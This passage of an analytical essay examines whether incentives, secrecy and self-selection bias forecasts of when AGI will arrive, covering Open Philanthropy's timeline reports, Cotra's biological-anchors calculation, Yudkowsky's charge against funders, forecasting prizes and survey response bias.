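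People who forecast early dates probably face less social disapproval now than they did then. In an interview excerpted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Hinton said the biggest change of the last few years was that "people who are hard to dismiss" now call AI dangerous. Fortune wrote in September 2026 that the public was more open to such warnings than ever.

### The fear of crying wolf

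Safety advocates have to worry about being wrong in public, and a missed early date is easier to notice than a missed late one. The post *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that the safety community "seriously reconsider the focus on doom" if 2028 feels much like the present. People who forecast 2060 would not face a similar review for 34 years.

Critics may attack a short timeline before its date has passed. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". One disappointing model in 2025 could not refute a forecast for 2027 or later, but advocates still had to answer for the disappointment. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who campaigns for AI safety, told Obsolete that the case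 for concern "isn't about imminence". That position suits an advocate who doesn't want to be judged by a date, although Russell had also declined to give one to the writer Martin Ford in 2018.

Experiments show that people hold back warnings to protect their reputations. Psychologists asked 397 Americans to imagine that they were experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus emerging within three years. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to warn society averaged 4.56 if they had to give their names and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. The experimenters had told everyone what probability to believe, so the fear of blame affected only their willingness to speak.

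The same team asked 500 authors from leading machine learning conferences to imagine warning about AI. The respondents worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely catastrophe than of a likely but smaller harm. This is fairly close to the survey of AI researchers Scott Alexander had suggested, but it covered imaginary warnings rather than actual forecasts.

If real forecasters behave similarly, the pressure is greatest on people with moderate views. A researcher who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within five years may think that worth a warning but will probably look foolish afterwards, while one who gives it 80% expects to look wise. The public would then hear mostly from the most confident believers and could easily assume they are typical.

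The psychologists found that people blame a warner less if the warner said how unlikely the danger was. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet proposes scoring a person's or movement's whole record of predictions, instead of denouncing each warning that doesn't come true. Either practice would make it safer to publish a small probability of early AGI.

### Forecasts kept confidential

The organisation in Taylor's essay announced an early date and hid its reasons, but some people kept the date private too. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) asked for evidence about what Open Philanthropy had believed before ChatGPT. One commenter recalled a private talk in 2018, given by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly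 would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

Gary Marcus thinks talk of imminent AGI has since had much the same effect. His *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* blames it for making governments "so covetous" of AI that they took it by force and started using unreliable systems in war. He and the hosts would presumably disagree about when AGI is coming, but they had similar fears about what happens when people say it is close.

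The talk is an example of strategic silence that makes public forecasts look later than private ones, the reverse of what Taylor alleged. The evidence is weak because it rests on one person's memory of an event seven years earlier, with no names or details. "Taking short timelines seriously" might also have meant giving them a 10% chance. A large funder listened to the hosts, so they may have lost little by staying silent in public.

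Another commenter on Taylor's essay gave a reason for not publishing technical arguments about timelines. A researcher might expect AGI soon because two existing technologies would fit together neatly, and publishing that argument would show everyone which two to combine. The commenter compared this to physicists openly discussing whether nuclear weapons were possible. Researchers who think AGI is far away have no such combination to keep secret, so they can publish their arguments more freely.

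Silence like this can mislead outsiders even if nobody lies. Suppose 40 out of 100 researchers expect AGI within 15 years, and half of those 40 keep quiet while everyone else speaks. Outsiders hear 80 forecasts, 20 of them short, and conclude that 25% of researchers have short timelines, when 40% do.

### Who gains from doubt

A company that wants to avoid regulation could gain by telling legislators that AGI is distant. Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the government and Krishnan is a technology investor, and both attacked the idea of imminent AGI while their allies worried about overregulation. This suggests that investors do not always gain from talk of early AGI, but it is weak evidence about what companies tell regulators, and Anthropic told the US government to expect powerful AI by early 2027. Company leaders who do change their stated dates to suit an audience may not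 have changed their beliefs.

Researchers who study the harms of existing AI compete for attention with concerns about AGI. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist, told Ford that the ethics of AGI was mostly "a distraction" from the problems of systems already in use. Work on biased or unreliable software looks more urgent if AGI is 80 years away than if it is five years away, and the opposite is true of MIRI's work. This incentive could affect what researchers believe as well as what they say. Still, Grosz's argument doesn't depend entirely on a late date, because present harms would deserve attention even if AGI arrived in 2030. Many people probably also chose to study those harms because they already thought AGI was distant.

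Professional critics' reputations, and sometimes their incomes, depend on their scepticism about AI. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna present Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast that ridicules claims about AI. In one episode they made fun of an AGI forecast and asked listeners to pre-order their book, *The AI Con*. They would find it awkward to announce a year later that AGI was close. But they were presumably sceptics before they wrote the book, and few books earn nearly as much as an Anthropic employee's shares. Publicly changing one's mind can also bring attention, as it did for Hinton in 2023.

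### Dread and base rates

Most people would rather not expect a catastrophe in their lifetime. When AGI began to look further off in 2025, the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time." His relief shows that he wanted a later date, but not that wanting it had affected his forecast. In the experiments that Krizan and Windschitl reviewed, wishes changed probability estimates only slightly. Dread could only delay the forecasts of people who think AGI would be dangerous, so it doesn't explain the late dates of people who think the danger is science fiction.

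Superforecasters may give late dates because they often start with a base rate, which is how frequently similar things have happened. Yudkowsky suspects that incentives matter too. He complains that a funder could hire superforecasters and be told that AI had a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, a standard that AI systems reached that year. He blames both whom funders select and researchers knowing "where their bread is buttered".

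But a base rate can produce a late date without help from any motive. By Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for events that have never happened, the chance of going another k years without AGI after n years without it is:

(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

AI research became a field in 1956, so n is 70. The chance falls to one half when k is 71, which gives a median of 2097. Counting instead from 2012, when deep learning had its first great success, gives an n of 14 and a median of 2041. Motivated reasoning could easily affect the choice of starting year, which moves the median by 56 years in this example, but the arithmetic after that is the same for everyone.

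The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey relied on more than a long base rate, since their median would probably fall well before 2097 even without the assumption that AGI arrives this century. They do have an incentive to be cautious, because they earned their reputations on questions with short deadlines, where predicting little change usually scores well. But they were rewarded for accuracy, so if this habit misleads them about AGI, they have misapplied a good method rather than believed what they wanted to believe.

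### Whether the two sets of biases cancel

The table compares each group's incentives. Nobody has measured their strength, so the last column is a judgement about which way each group's incentives push overall. Funders are especially hard to judge. They might favour an early date because it would justify past grants, but one commenter had heard that Open Philanthropy avoided association with MIRI because academics considered its staff cranks.

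| Group | Towards earlier dates | Towards later dates | What the later pressures mostly affect | Net direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety nonprofits | Donations, friends, a sense of importance | Fear of crying wolf, secrecy, dread | Speech | Earlier for full-time campaigners, unknown for others |
| Funders | Making past grants look wise | Respectability among academics | Speech | Unknown |
| Company staff | Shares, colleagues | Fear of losing their jobs, dread | Belief | Probably earlier |
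| Company leaders | Investors, recruitment | Regulators, public alarm | Speech | Earlier when raising money, otherwise unknown |
| Academics | Grants, publicity | Ridicule, fear of an AI winter | Both | Probably later in 2018, unknown now |
| Critics | Attention for changing sides | Reputation, book sales, rival causes | Both | Later |

The biases toward earlier and later dates would cancel only if they were equally strong and acted on the same people. Suppose the evidence supports a median of 2045, but campaigners say 2035 and academics say 2055. The average of the two groups is correct, but every individual is off by ten years. A journalist who interviews three campaigners for every academic will get an average of 2040, and a donor who listens only to campaigners will get 2035.

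Opposing biases in the same person don't reliably cancel either. If one pressure makes a person's date earlier and another makes it later, each by an independent amount equally likely to be anything from zero to ten years, the shifts average out to zero across many people. But the average person's date is still off by about 3.3 years, too early for some and too late for others.

When academics hide short timelines, the average public forecast becomes later, which may offset the effect of campaigners who exaggerate how close advanced AI is. Even if the average comes out right, outsiders still lose the most informative kind of forecast, one that goes against its author's incentives.

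## Open Philanthropy's timeline research and the charge that funders shape forecasts

Open Philanthropy's forecasts are easier to check than most funders' because it published long reports explaining how it reached them. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By Taylor's reasoning, a funder that has spent heavily on AI risk should want to hear that AGI is near. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks Open Philanthropy instead paid for forecasts that put AGI too far away, and promoted them over better ones.

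### Three reports and their reviewers

Open Philanthropy's staff wrote its three main timeline reports. Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors" appeared in 2020 and became the best-known AI forecast of the next few years. In 2021, Tom Davidson published a report on "semi-informative priors", and in 2023 he published a model of how AI progress might accelerate.

Davidson's 2021 report asked how likely AGI would be if all anyone knew was how long people had been trying to build it. Laplace's rule answers that question too generously, because it gives a project a 50% chance of succeeding in its very first year. Davidson thought about 1 in 300 was more reasonable for AGI. If the chance in the first year is 1/f, the earlier formula for k more years without AGI after n becomes:

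(f + n − 1) / (f + n + k − 1)

Setting f to 2 gives Laplace's rule. With f at 300, 64 years elapsed (1956 to 2020) and 16 remaining, the formula gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson's central estimate was higher, at 8%, because he also measured effort by the number of researchers and the amount of computing, which were growing quickly.

As the AI Futures Project explains in *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's method of estimating how much computation AGI would need, but added the effect of AI taking over parts of AI research. That speeds up the remaining research, so the model's median for AGI was about 2043, a decade earlier than Cotra's.

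People outside Open Philanthropy saw Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) before it was published. In the acknowledgements, he thanked Carl Shulman for many of the core ideas, the research group Epoch for programming the model, and 27 people for feedback. Those 27 included Holden Karnofsky, who had long led Open Philanthropy, as well as Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares. One reviewer wrote in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that they had read the summaries and a few other parts in depth and skimmed the rest. Most of the 27 came from the same community, so their errors were probably correlated.

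### How Cotra's calculation worked

Cotra was forecasting transformative AI in a demanding sense. It had to be capable of making the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or 20% to 30% a year. The calculation had three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020.
2. Project how much "effective compute" the largest training run will use in each later year.
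3. Find the year when the available amount passes the required amount.

The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Nobody knew how many FLOPs a transformative AI would need, so Cotra estimated the number using six weighted comparisons with biology. The figures below are medians from a passage of the report quoted by a commenter on Yudkowsky's December 2025 post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. The last two columns show how fast Cotra expected better algorithms to reduce each requirement and the largest total reduction she allowed.

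| Anchor | FLOPs needed in 2020 | Requirement halves every | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation from birth to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Brain-sized network, tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-sized network, tasks lasting hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
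| Brain-sized network, tasks lasting weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| All animal brains throughout evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The anchors span 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which struck many readers as absurd. Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. But Scott Alexander points out in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that the extremes roughly cancel, and that using only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network trained on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the answer. Either way, transformative AI was estimated to need about 12 orders of magnitude more than the 10²³ FLOPs used to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020.

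Effective compute measures the size of a training run after allowing for better algorithms. Open Philanthropy later wrote it as a product:

effective compute = quality of software × FLOPs per dollar × dollars spent

An algorithm that needs half as many FLOPs for the same result therefore counts as a doubling of compute. Cotra projected all three factors and arrived at a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. (Later accounts give the median as 2050 or 2053.)

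### The growth rate that was too low

Cotra's largest known error was in the growth of effective compute. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch's data show it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computing, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%.

At a constant growth rate g, crossing 12 orders of magnitude takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years. The table shows the results for Cotra's inputs and for corrected ones.

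| Inputs | Compute, yearly growth | Algorithms, yearly growth | Effective compute, yearly growth | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.8x | 1.3x | 3.6x | 22 |
| Cotra's, with the algorithm data left unadjusted | 2.8x | 1.7x | 4.7x | 18 |
| Cotra's, with the measured rate for algorithms | 2.8x | 3.0x | 8.3x | 13 |
| All measured | 3.6x | 3.0x | 10.7x | 12 |

Counting from 2020, Cotra's inputs give 2042 and the measured inputs give 2032. Cotra's actual median was later than 2042 because growth slows in the full model as the size of the economy constrains spending and algorithms reach the limits in the earlier table. Those limits now also look too tight. At 3x a year, algorithms improve 100-fold in a little over four years, so the progress that Cotra spread over two decades or more for the two smallest anchors would have been complete by about 2024.

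The second row of the table is evidence about whether Cotra's judgement leaned towards a particular date. The estimate for algorithms came mainly from one paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown compared six image-recognition systems built between 2012 and 2019. They found that the computation needed to match the 2012 system had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test they are aiming at than on a broad ability nobody has yet built. That adjustment was Cotra's own choice, and it made the forecast date about four years later. The other six years of the error came from the data, because image recognition was a fairly easy task by then and later research found much faster progress on hard ones.

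Cotra had warned that readers might want to change this input and that it had received the least research time of the model's four main parts. The blogger Nostalgebraist also noticed the weakness but mentioned it only in an aside.

Even the corrected rate is uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that between 2023 and 2025, the computation needed to match an existing AI fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, counting improvements made after the main training run.

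Corrected inputs also move the date in Davidson's model forward to about 2030. When John Crox did the recalculation in 2025, Epoch's growth figures, to which Alexander credits the change, moved full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Most of the remaining shift came from Crox's estimate that the AI of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which he admitted was hard to ground in data. Crox's judgement call, made when early dates were popular, moved the date several years earlier, whereas Cotra's, made in 2020 when late dates were respectable, moved it several years later. We would expect this pattern if forecasters lean towards the opinion around them, but two cases can't establish that they do.

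Daniel Kokotajlo had already shown how much the answer depended on such choices. Soon after Cotra's spreadsheet appeared, he changed each number to one he thought more accurate and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, people didn't admit that they started with an intuition and chose the numbers afterwards. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuition, but agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

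### Yudkowsky's charge

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy's late AI timelines and low estimates of danger controlled its grants, and that it promoted them "at the expense of saner beliefs". He recalled its staff telling him that MIRI's funding would depend on the view represented by two reports, Cotra's and Joe Carlsmith's, and that anyone who wanted money should therefore argue from those premises. Carlsmith's report put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. As with the superforecasters, Yudkowsky blamed both the funder's choice of people and those people's wish to please the funder.

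On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he also posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he called the staff "very earnest people" whose beliefs were "ultimately self-serving". He did not accuse anyone of lying, but he thought they did not realise how hard it is to keep what funders and friends want to hear from influencing a forecast. His explanation is almost the same as Taylor's theory of hidden self-deception, except that the bias runs in the opposite direction.

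Yudkowsky has a stake in this too. MIRI wanted more money from Open Philanthropy than it got, and he would look better if the funder's judgement had been corrupt. But he asked for contrary evidence, and insiders supplied some.

### What insiders replied

A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that Open Philanthropy funded, accepted part of the charge. He agreed that in about 2020 Open Philanthropy's view amounted to a median timeline of 30 years and a 10% risk of ruin. But he denied that it set out to promote these beliefs, and thought it had published them to improve the debate.

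Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, disputed that Open Philanthropy's late median forecast determined its spending. He thought most of its AI safety money went to work aimed at earlier and more dangerous scenarios than Yudkowsky described, and that many of its staff expected transformative AI in less than 30 years. As evidence he cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky justified prioritizing AI risk by a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. Redwood has received large grants from Open Philanthropy, so Shlegeris had reason to think well of it, but he also knew its grantmaking far better than most critics did.

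Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought that if a funder tells researchers the danger is probably remote but asks for some papers just in case, those papers will do more harm than good. But his objection had shifted from which scenarios the money was for to the kind of work it paid for.

The Berkeley researcher also described an attempt to prevent the influence Yudkowsky suspected. Someone at Open Philanthropy once refused to give him their opinion on a question because they didn't want grantees adapting to their beliefs. He found this frustrating and told them that his group was too opinionated to be swayed. His story seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's memory of staff explaining which views MIRI should address, but different employees may have behaved differently. Refusing to share an opinion also achieves little once the funder has published its forecast at great length. The researcher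 accepted that some people in the field may have conformed anyway, but thought they did so mostly because Open Philanthropy's staff had a reputation for thinking well. He added that Yudkowsky's own admirers defer to him for similar reasons.

Davidson's 2023 model came out about two months after ChatGPT made short timelines respectable, so a cynic might suppose that Open Philanthropy's managers had held it back until then. The Berkeley researcher replied that a dysfunctional bureaucracy could not have noticed the change in mood, revised its strategy, approved the report and polished it in two months. Someone who helped build the model added that its main argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT.

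This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was funding research that pointed to earlier dates while such dates were still unfashionable. It is weaker evidence against a deliberate delay in publication, because holding back a finished report until a better moment would leave the same record. But Open Philanthropy's reports normally went through more than a year of work and a slow round of expert review, which explains the wait without anyone deliberately causing it.

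Yudkowsky had also blamed "Oxford EA", meaning effective altruists around Oxford University. The philosopher Toby Ord answered with records of a 2017 exercise in which eight people from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a probability curve for AGI without seeing the others'. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value, 2034, is almost two decades earlier than the median Cotra published three years later. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered people close to Open Philanthropy as generally expecting AI sooner than Cotra did in her report.

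If MacAskill is right, Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast gave a later date than the people around it privately expected. A wish to seem respectable could explain the gap, but Cotra may also have honestly calculated a later date than her friends guessed. She told readers in footnotes that advisers she respected had shorter timelines.

Neither side gave an example of a researcher who had changed a forecast to please Open Philanthropy, or of a proposal it had rejected because the applicant expected AGI too soon.

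### The grant to MIRI

One commenter in the thread claimed that Open Philanthropy could have given MIRI anywhere from $500,000 to $1.5 million in 2016, and chose the lowest figure "for signaling reasons". Open Philanthropy explained the grant in detail at the time, so readers can check the claim.

The charge is partly right. Open Philanthropy wrote that it could have justified any grant to MIRI from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk. A year later, its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2017)* added that a large grant might have signalled too strong an endorsement.

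But Open Philanthropy refused the larger sum mainly because it doubted the value of MIRI's research. It had asked four technical advisers and eight academics to review recent work, and one of its staff spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme. The reviewers mostly found the results "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". As a whole, the work looked like what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress.

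The reviewers strongly agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. This reason fits poorly with Yudkowsky's account, because it means Open Philanthropy marked MIRI down partly for doing research that suited a late arrival, not for warning of an early one. Two of the four advisers, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, later co-founded Anthropic, which bet on the scenario they had asked about. Taylor, whose essay appeared three years later, was an author of one of the papers under review and so had seen firsthand how a funder's interest in early scenarios could count against slower, more theoretical research.

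The grant was also less of a snub than the thread suggested. MIRI (2016) announced it as the largest grant the organization had ever received. In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, and in 2019 it awarded $2.65 million over two years.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Two funders offered large prizes to anyone who could show that they were wrong about AI. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced its contest in September 2022. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) listed the fund's probabilities at the time and the prizes it would pay for changing them.

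| Question | Current estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Catastrophe from losing control of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

The terms slightly favoured sceptics of short timelines. Moving a 20% estimate down to 10% takes evidence that cuts the odds by a factor of 2.25, from 1:4 to 1:9, while moving it up to 45% means multiplying them by about 3.3. For the top prize, the odds had to fall by a factor of about 8 or rise by a factor of about 12. A funder that mainly wanted arguments for short timelines would have had little reason to make it easier to win by arguing for long ones.

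The fund would judge the entries itself, however, and it acknowledged that entrants "could reasonably doubt" that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit it if the spending had been a mistake. It therefore arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some of the entries and award extra prizes if they disagreed with the fund's decisions. FTX went bankrupt before anyone could find out whether this worked. Nick Beckstead, who had resigned as head of the fund, wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

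Beckstead's probabilities are also an example of one funder's research influencing another's forecasts. He had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, where he led the investigation of MIRI. He relied on Davidson's 8% by 2036 to explain his 20%, and he noted that his view of how much computation AGI would need was close to Cotra's. Treating the two funders' forecasts as separate opinions would therefore count much of the same work twice.

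Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 on the chance of AGI by 2043 and the risk of catastrophe, and received 135 entries. It awarded two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000, for a total of $225,000. It gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, and called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its views.

The winning entries argued that AI was less dangerous or further away than the judges believed. Only one, by Basil Halperin and two colleagues, was mainly about when AGI would arrive. They reasoned that people who expected AGI to make them rich or kill them would save less, which would push up interest rates. Because rates were low, they concluded that either AGI was not close or the markets were wrong. Several readers thought the essay had proved only what everyone already knew, that investors weren't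 thinking about AGI. Zvi Mowshowitz had written a rebuttal and regretted not entering it.

Yudkowsky has since cited the contest as a sign that Open Philanthropy rewards reassurance. Jason Schukraft, who announced the results, said it was natural that the winners were more sceptical than the judges, because the judges wanted the best challenges to their own views. He also said the essays hadn't changed the judges' minds much.

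That explains the essays about AI's dangers better than the one about when AGI would arrive. The judges' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%, so a strong argument for 80% would have challenged all of them. At least one entry, by the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, argued in that direction. It listed reasons to expect AI sooner than Cotra's model predicted, including faster progress in algorithms. The entry did not win a prize, although Hobbhahn was right about the input that mattered most.

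Six winners are still a small sample, and nobody has published how many good entries argued each way. If half of the good entries were sceptical, all six winners would be sceptical by chance in one contest out of 64. If 80% were, it would happen about a quarter of the time. The result is consistent with a preference for reassuring arguments, but it does not support the idea that this funder was paying people to say that AGI was near.

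### What a late forecast does to the original charge

Cotra's error counts against the simplest version of Taylor's charge as it applies to funders. Open Philanthropy had committed its money and reputation to AI risk by 2016, and a forecast with an early date would have made that decision look wise. Yet its main forecast underestimated progress, and the adjustment Cotra was freest to choose made the date later.

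A subtler version of the charge survives, that a median of 2052 was convenient for a funder. Compared with the 2099 average in Ford's 2018 interviews, it was alarming enough to justify grants but not so alarming that academics would laugh. Such a bias could have arisen without anyone intending it. People may stop checking once an answer suits them, and Cotra spent the least time on the input that would have produced a shocking one. But this explanation fits almost any date between about 2035 and 2060, so its fit with 2052 is hardly evidence for it. An author short of time and data would have made the same mistake even without this bias.

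It is also too early to say how late the forecast was, because transformative AI has not arrived. Alexander calls its conclusion 20 years too late, but he is comparing it with what forecasters now expect. Measurements have shown that the growth rate was wrong, but the date may still be right. In December 2025, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize with a stake in fast automation, still put his median for transformative AI at around 2045, using Cotra's strict definition. If he is right, Cotra's 2052 will be closer than the 2030 that the corrected version of Davidson's model gives.

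None of this clears the other groups that Taylor accused. Open Philanthropy's staff could not get rich by forecasting an early date, as a company's shareholders can, and they did not need to alarm donors to keep their jobs, but they did care what academics thought of them. If incentives shaped their forecasts at all, they probably made the forecasts later.

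## Self-selection into safety work and AI companies

A group can predict that AGI will arrive decades earlier than outsiders predict, even if none of its members reasoned badly. People who already expect AGI soon have more reason to take a job in AI safety or at an AI company, so the group they form will have short timelines from the start. An outsider who doesn't see how the group formed could easily mistake its short timelines for motivated reasoning.

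### How a group starts out early

Suppose that in 2015 a large number of people consider working on AGI. They have all studied the evidence honestly, but they have read different things, so their median dates follow a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 12 years. Only those with a median before 2038 join, because the others think the work can wait. The average date among the joiners is:

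μ − σ × φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here μ is everyone's average forecast (2050), σ is the standard deviation (12 years), and z is the cutoff's distance from the average in standard deviations (−1). The height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff, φ(z), is 0.242, and the share of people below the cutoff, Φ(z), is 0.159. The joiners' average is therefore about 2032, 18 years earlier than everyone's average, even though nobody has changed their forecast.

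| Latest median among joiners | Share who join | Joiners' average | Everyone else's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 50% | 2040 | 2060 |
| 2044 | 31% | 2036 | 2056 |
| 2038 | 16% | 2032 | 2053 |
| 2032 | 7% | 2027 | 2052 |

People don't choose careers by such a strict rule. If those with medians before 2038 were five times as likely to join as everyone else, the joiners' average would be about 2043, only seven years early.

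After joining, someone who finds that all their colleagues expect AGI by 2038 may become more confident in that forecast, forgetting that people who expect AGI later chose not to join. They can make this mistake without wanting AGI to be near.

### How pay keeps the believers

Pay can also select for people who expect AGI soon. Suppose two employees of an AI company own identical shares, which will be worth $10 million if AGI comes soon and $2 million if it doesn't. One thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI comes soon and values the shares at $6.8 million (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2). The other thinks the chance is 20% and values them at $3.6 million. If an employer outside AI offers each $5 million to leave and give up the shares, only the second accepts.

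If an employee stays at an AI company because they expect AGI soon, that belief explains why they still own valuable shares. A critic would cite the same belief and shares as evidence of motivated reasoning.

Employees stay if they put the chance of "soon" above 37.5%, the point at which their shares are worth $5 million. An employee whose estimate falls from 60% to 30% will leave, and the next staff survey won't include them. Better outside offers make the remaining staff more extreme. If the offer were $7 million, the employee at 60% would also leave, and only people above 62.5% would stay. This selection is weaker in practice, because people also stay for their friends or the work itself, and because many of the best outside offers come from other AI companies and consist largely of shares.

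### AGI researchers and other AI researchers

The oldest data on group differences come from a collection of 257 AI predictions made since 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and reported that the 62 by experts looked much like the 33 by non-experts. That would have been evidence against selection, since only the experts had chosen to work in the field.

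Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the finding resulted from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala accepted this. They had apparently misread a column that recorded whether each prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, appeared on both sides of the comparison.

Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies AI forecasts. The group cleaned up the collection, which cut it to 65 predictions, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, and then sorted the forecasters by what they worked on. The dates below come from its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* and cover only predictions made since 2000. Each is the year by which the median member of a group seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not.

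| Group | People | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

AGI researchers predicted that human-level AI would arrive 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did, and about 85% of them gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. But the groups are tiny, and the person who sorted the researchers into them did it quickly and probably already knew some of their predictions. People who volunteer public predictions also tend to give earlier dates than people who answer surveys, so selection affects who speaks publicly as well as who joins the field.

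Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considered three explanations for the gap between AGI researchers' predictions and those of other researchers. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people commonly do. They may know something that other researchers haven't learned yet. Or optimists may be more likely to enter the subfield, and Grace found it hard to imagine that this explained none of the gap. She hoped the shape of each group's distribution of predicted dates would show which explanation was right, but all three would produce similar shapes.

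AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that selection can account for at most the whole gap of roughly two decades. This is a reasonable guess, but the effect could be larger. If working on AGI teaches people how hard it is, their expertise would push their forecasts later and hide part of the selection effect.

In Armstrong's corrected analysis of the predictions he and Sotala collected, 54% of AGI researchers' predictions put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers' and 13% of the "others". Self-selection would produce this cluster in every decade, even if the predictions weren't self-serving. Someone who expects AGI in about 20 years has good reason to start working on it, while someone who expects it in 60 can leave it to the next generation. A more cynical explanation is that a date 10 to 25 years away makes a researcher's work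 seem relevant but can't be proved wrong during the researcher's career.

The 2012 paper also tested directly for wishful thinking, and the spreadsheet error doesn't affect this test. It checked a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Of these, 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, about what chance would produce if the dates were spread evenly over 50 years.

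### Who answers surveys

Surveys can also select for people with short timelines, if those people are more likely to reply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes how AI Impacts tried to prevent this in the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and received 2,778 responses, 15% of those invited. It paid respondents $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and the invitation said only that the survey concerned "the future of AI progress". However, the emails linked to earlier surveys, so curious recipients could find out more.

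To check for bias, the survey team compared public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, so company staff were underrepresented. Highly cited researchers were also less likely to respond, but neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on the dates people gave. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when AI would surpass people at every task, so most were not enthusiasts eager to share a forecast.

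These checks are reassuring, but they can't show what the other 85% believed. If half of the respondents expected AGI by some date, but people who expected it by then were twice as likely to respond, the true share would be only a third.

Selection can also affect who thinks about AI's dangers. Respondents who had thought a lot about human extinction from AI gave it a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Thinking about it may have made them more worried, but Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about AI's dangers because they are already worried.

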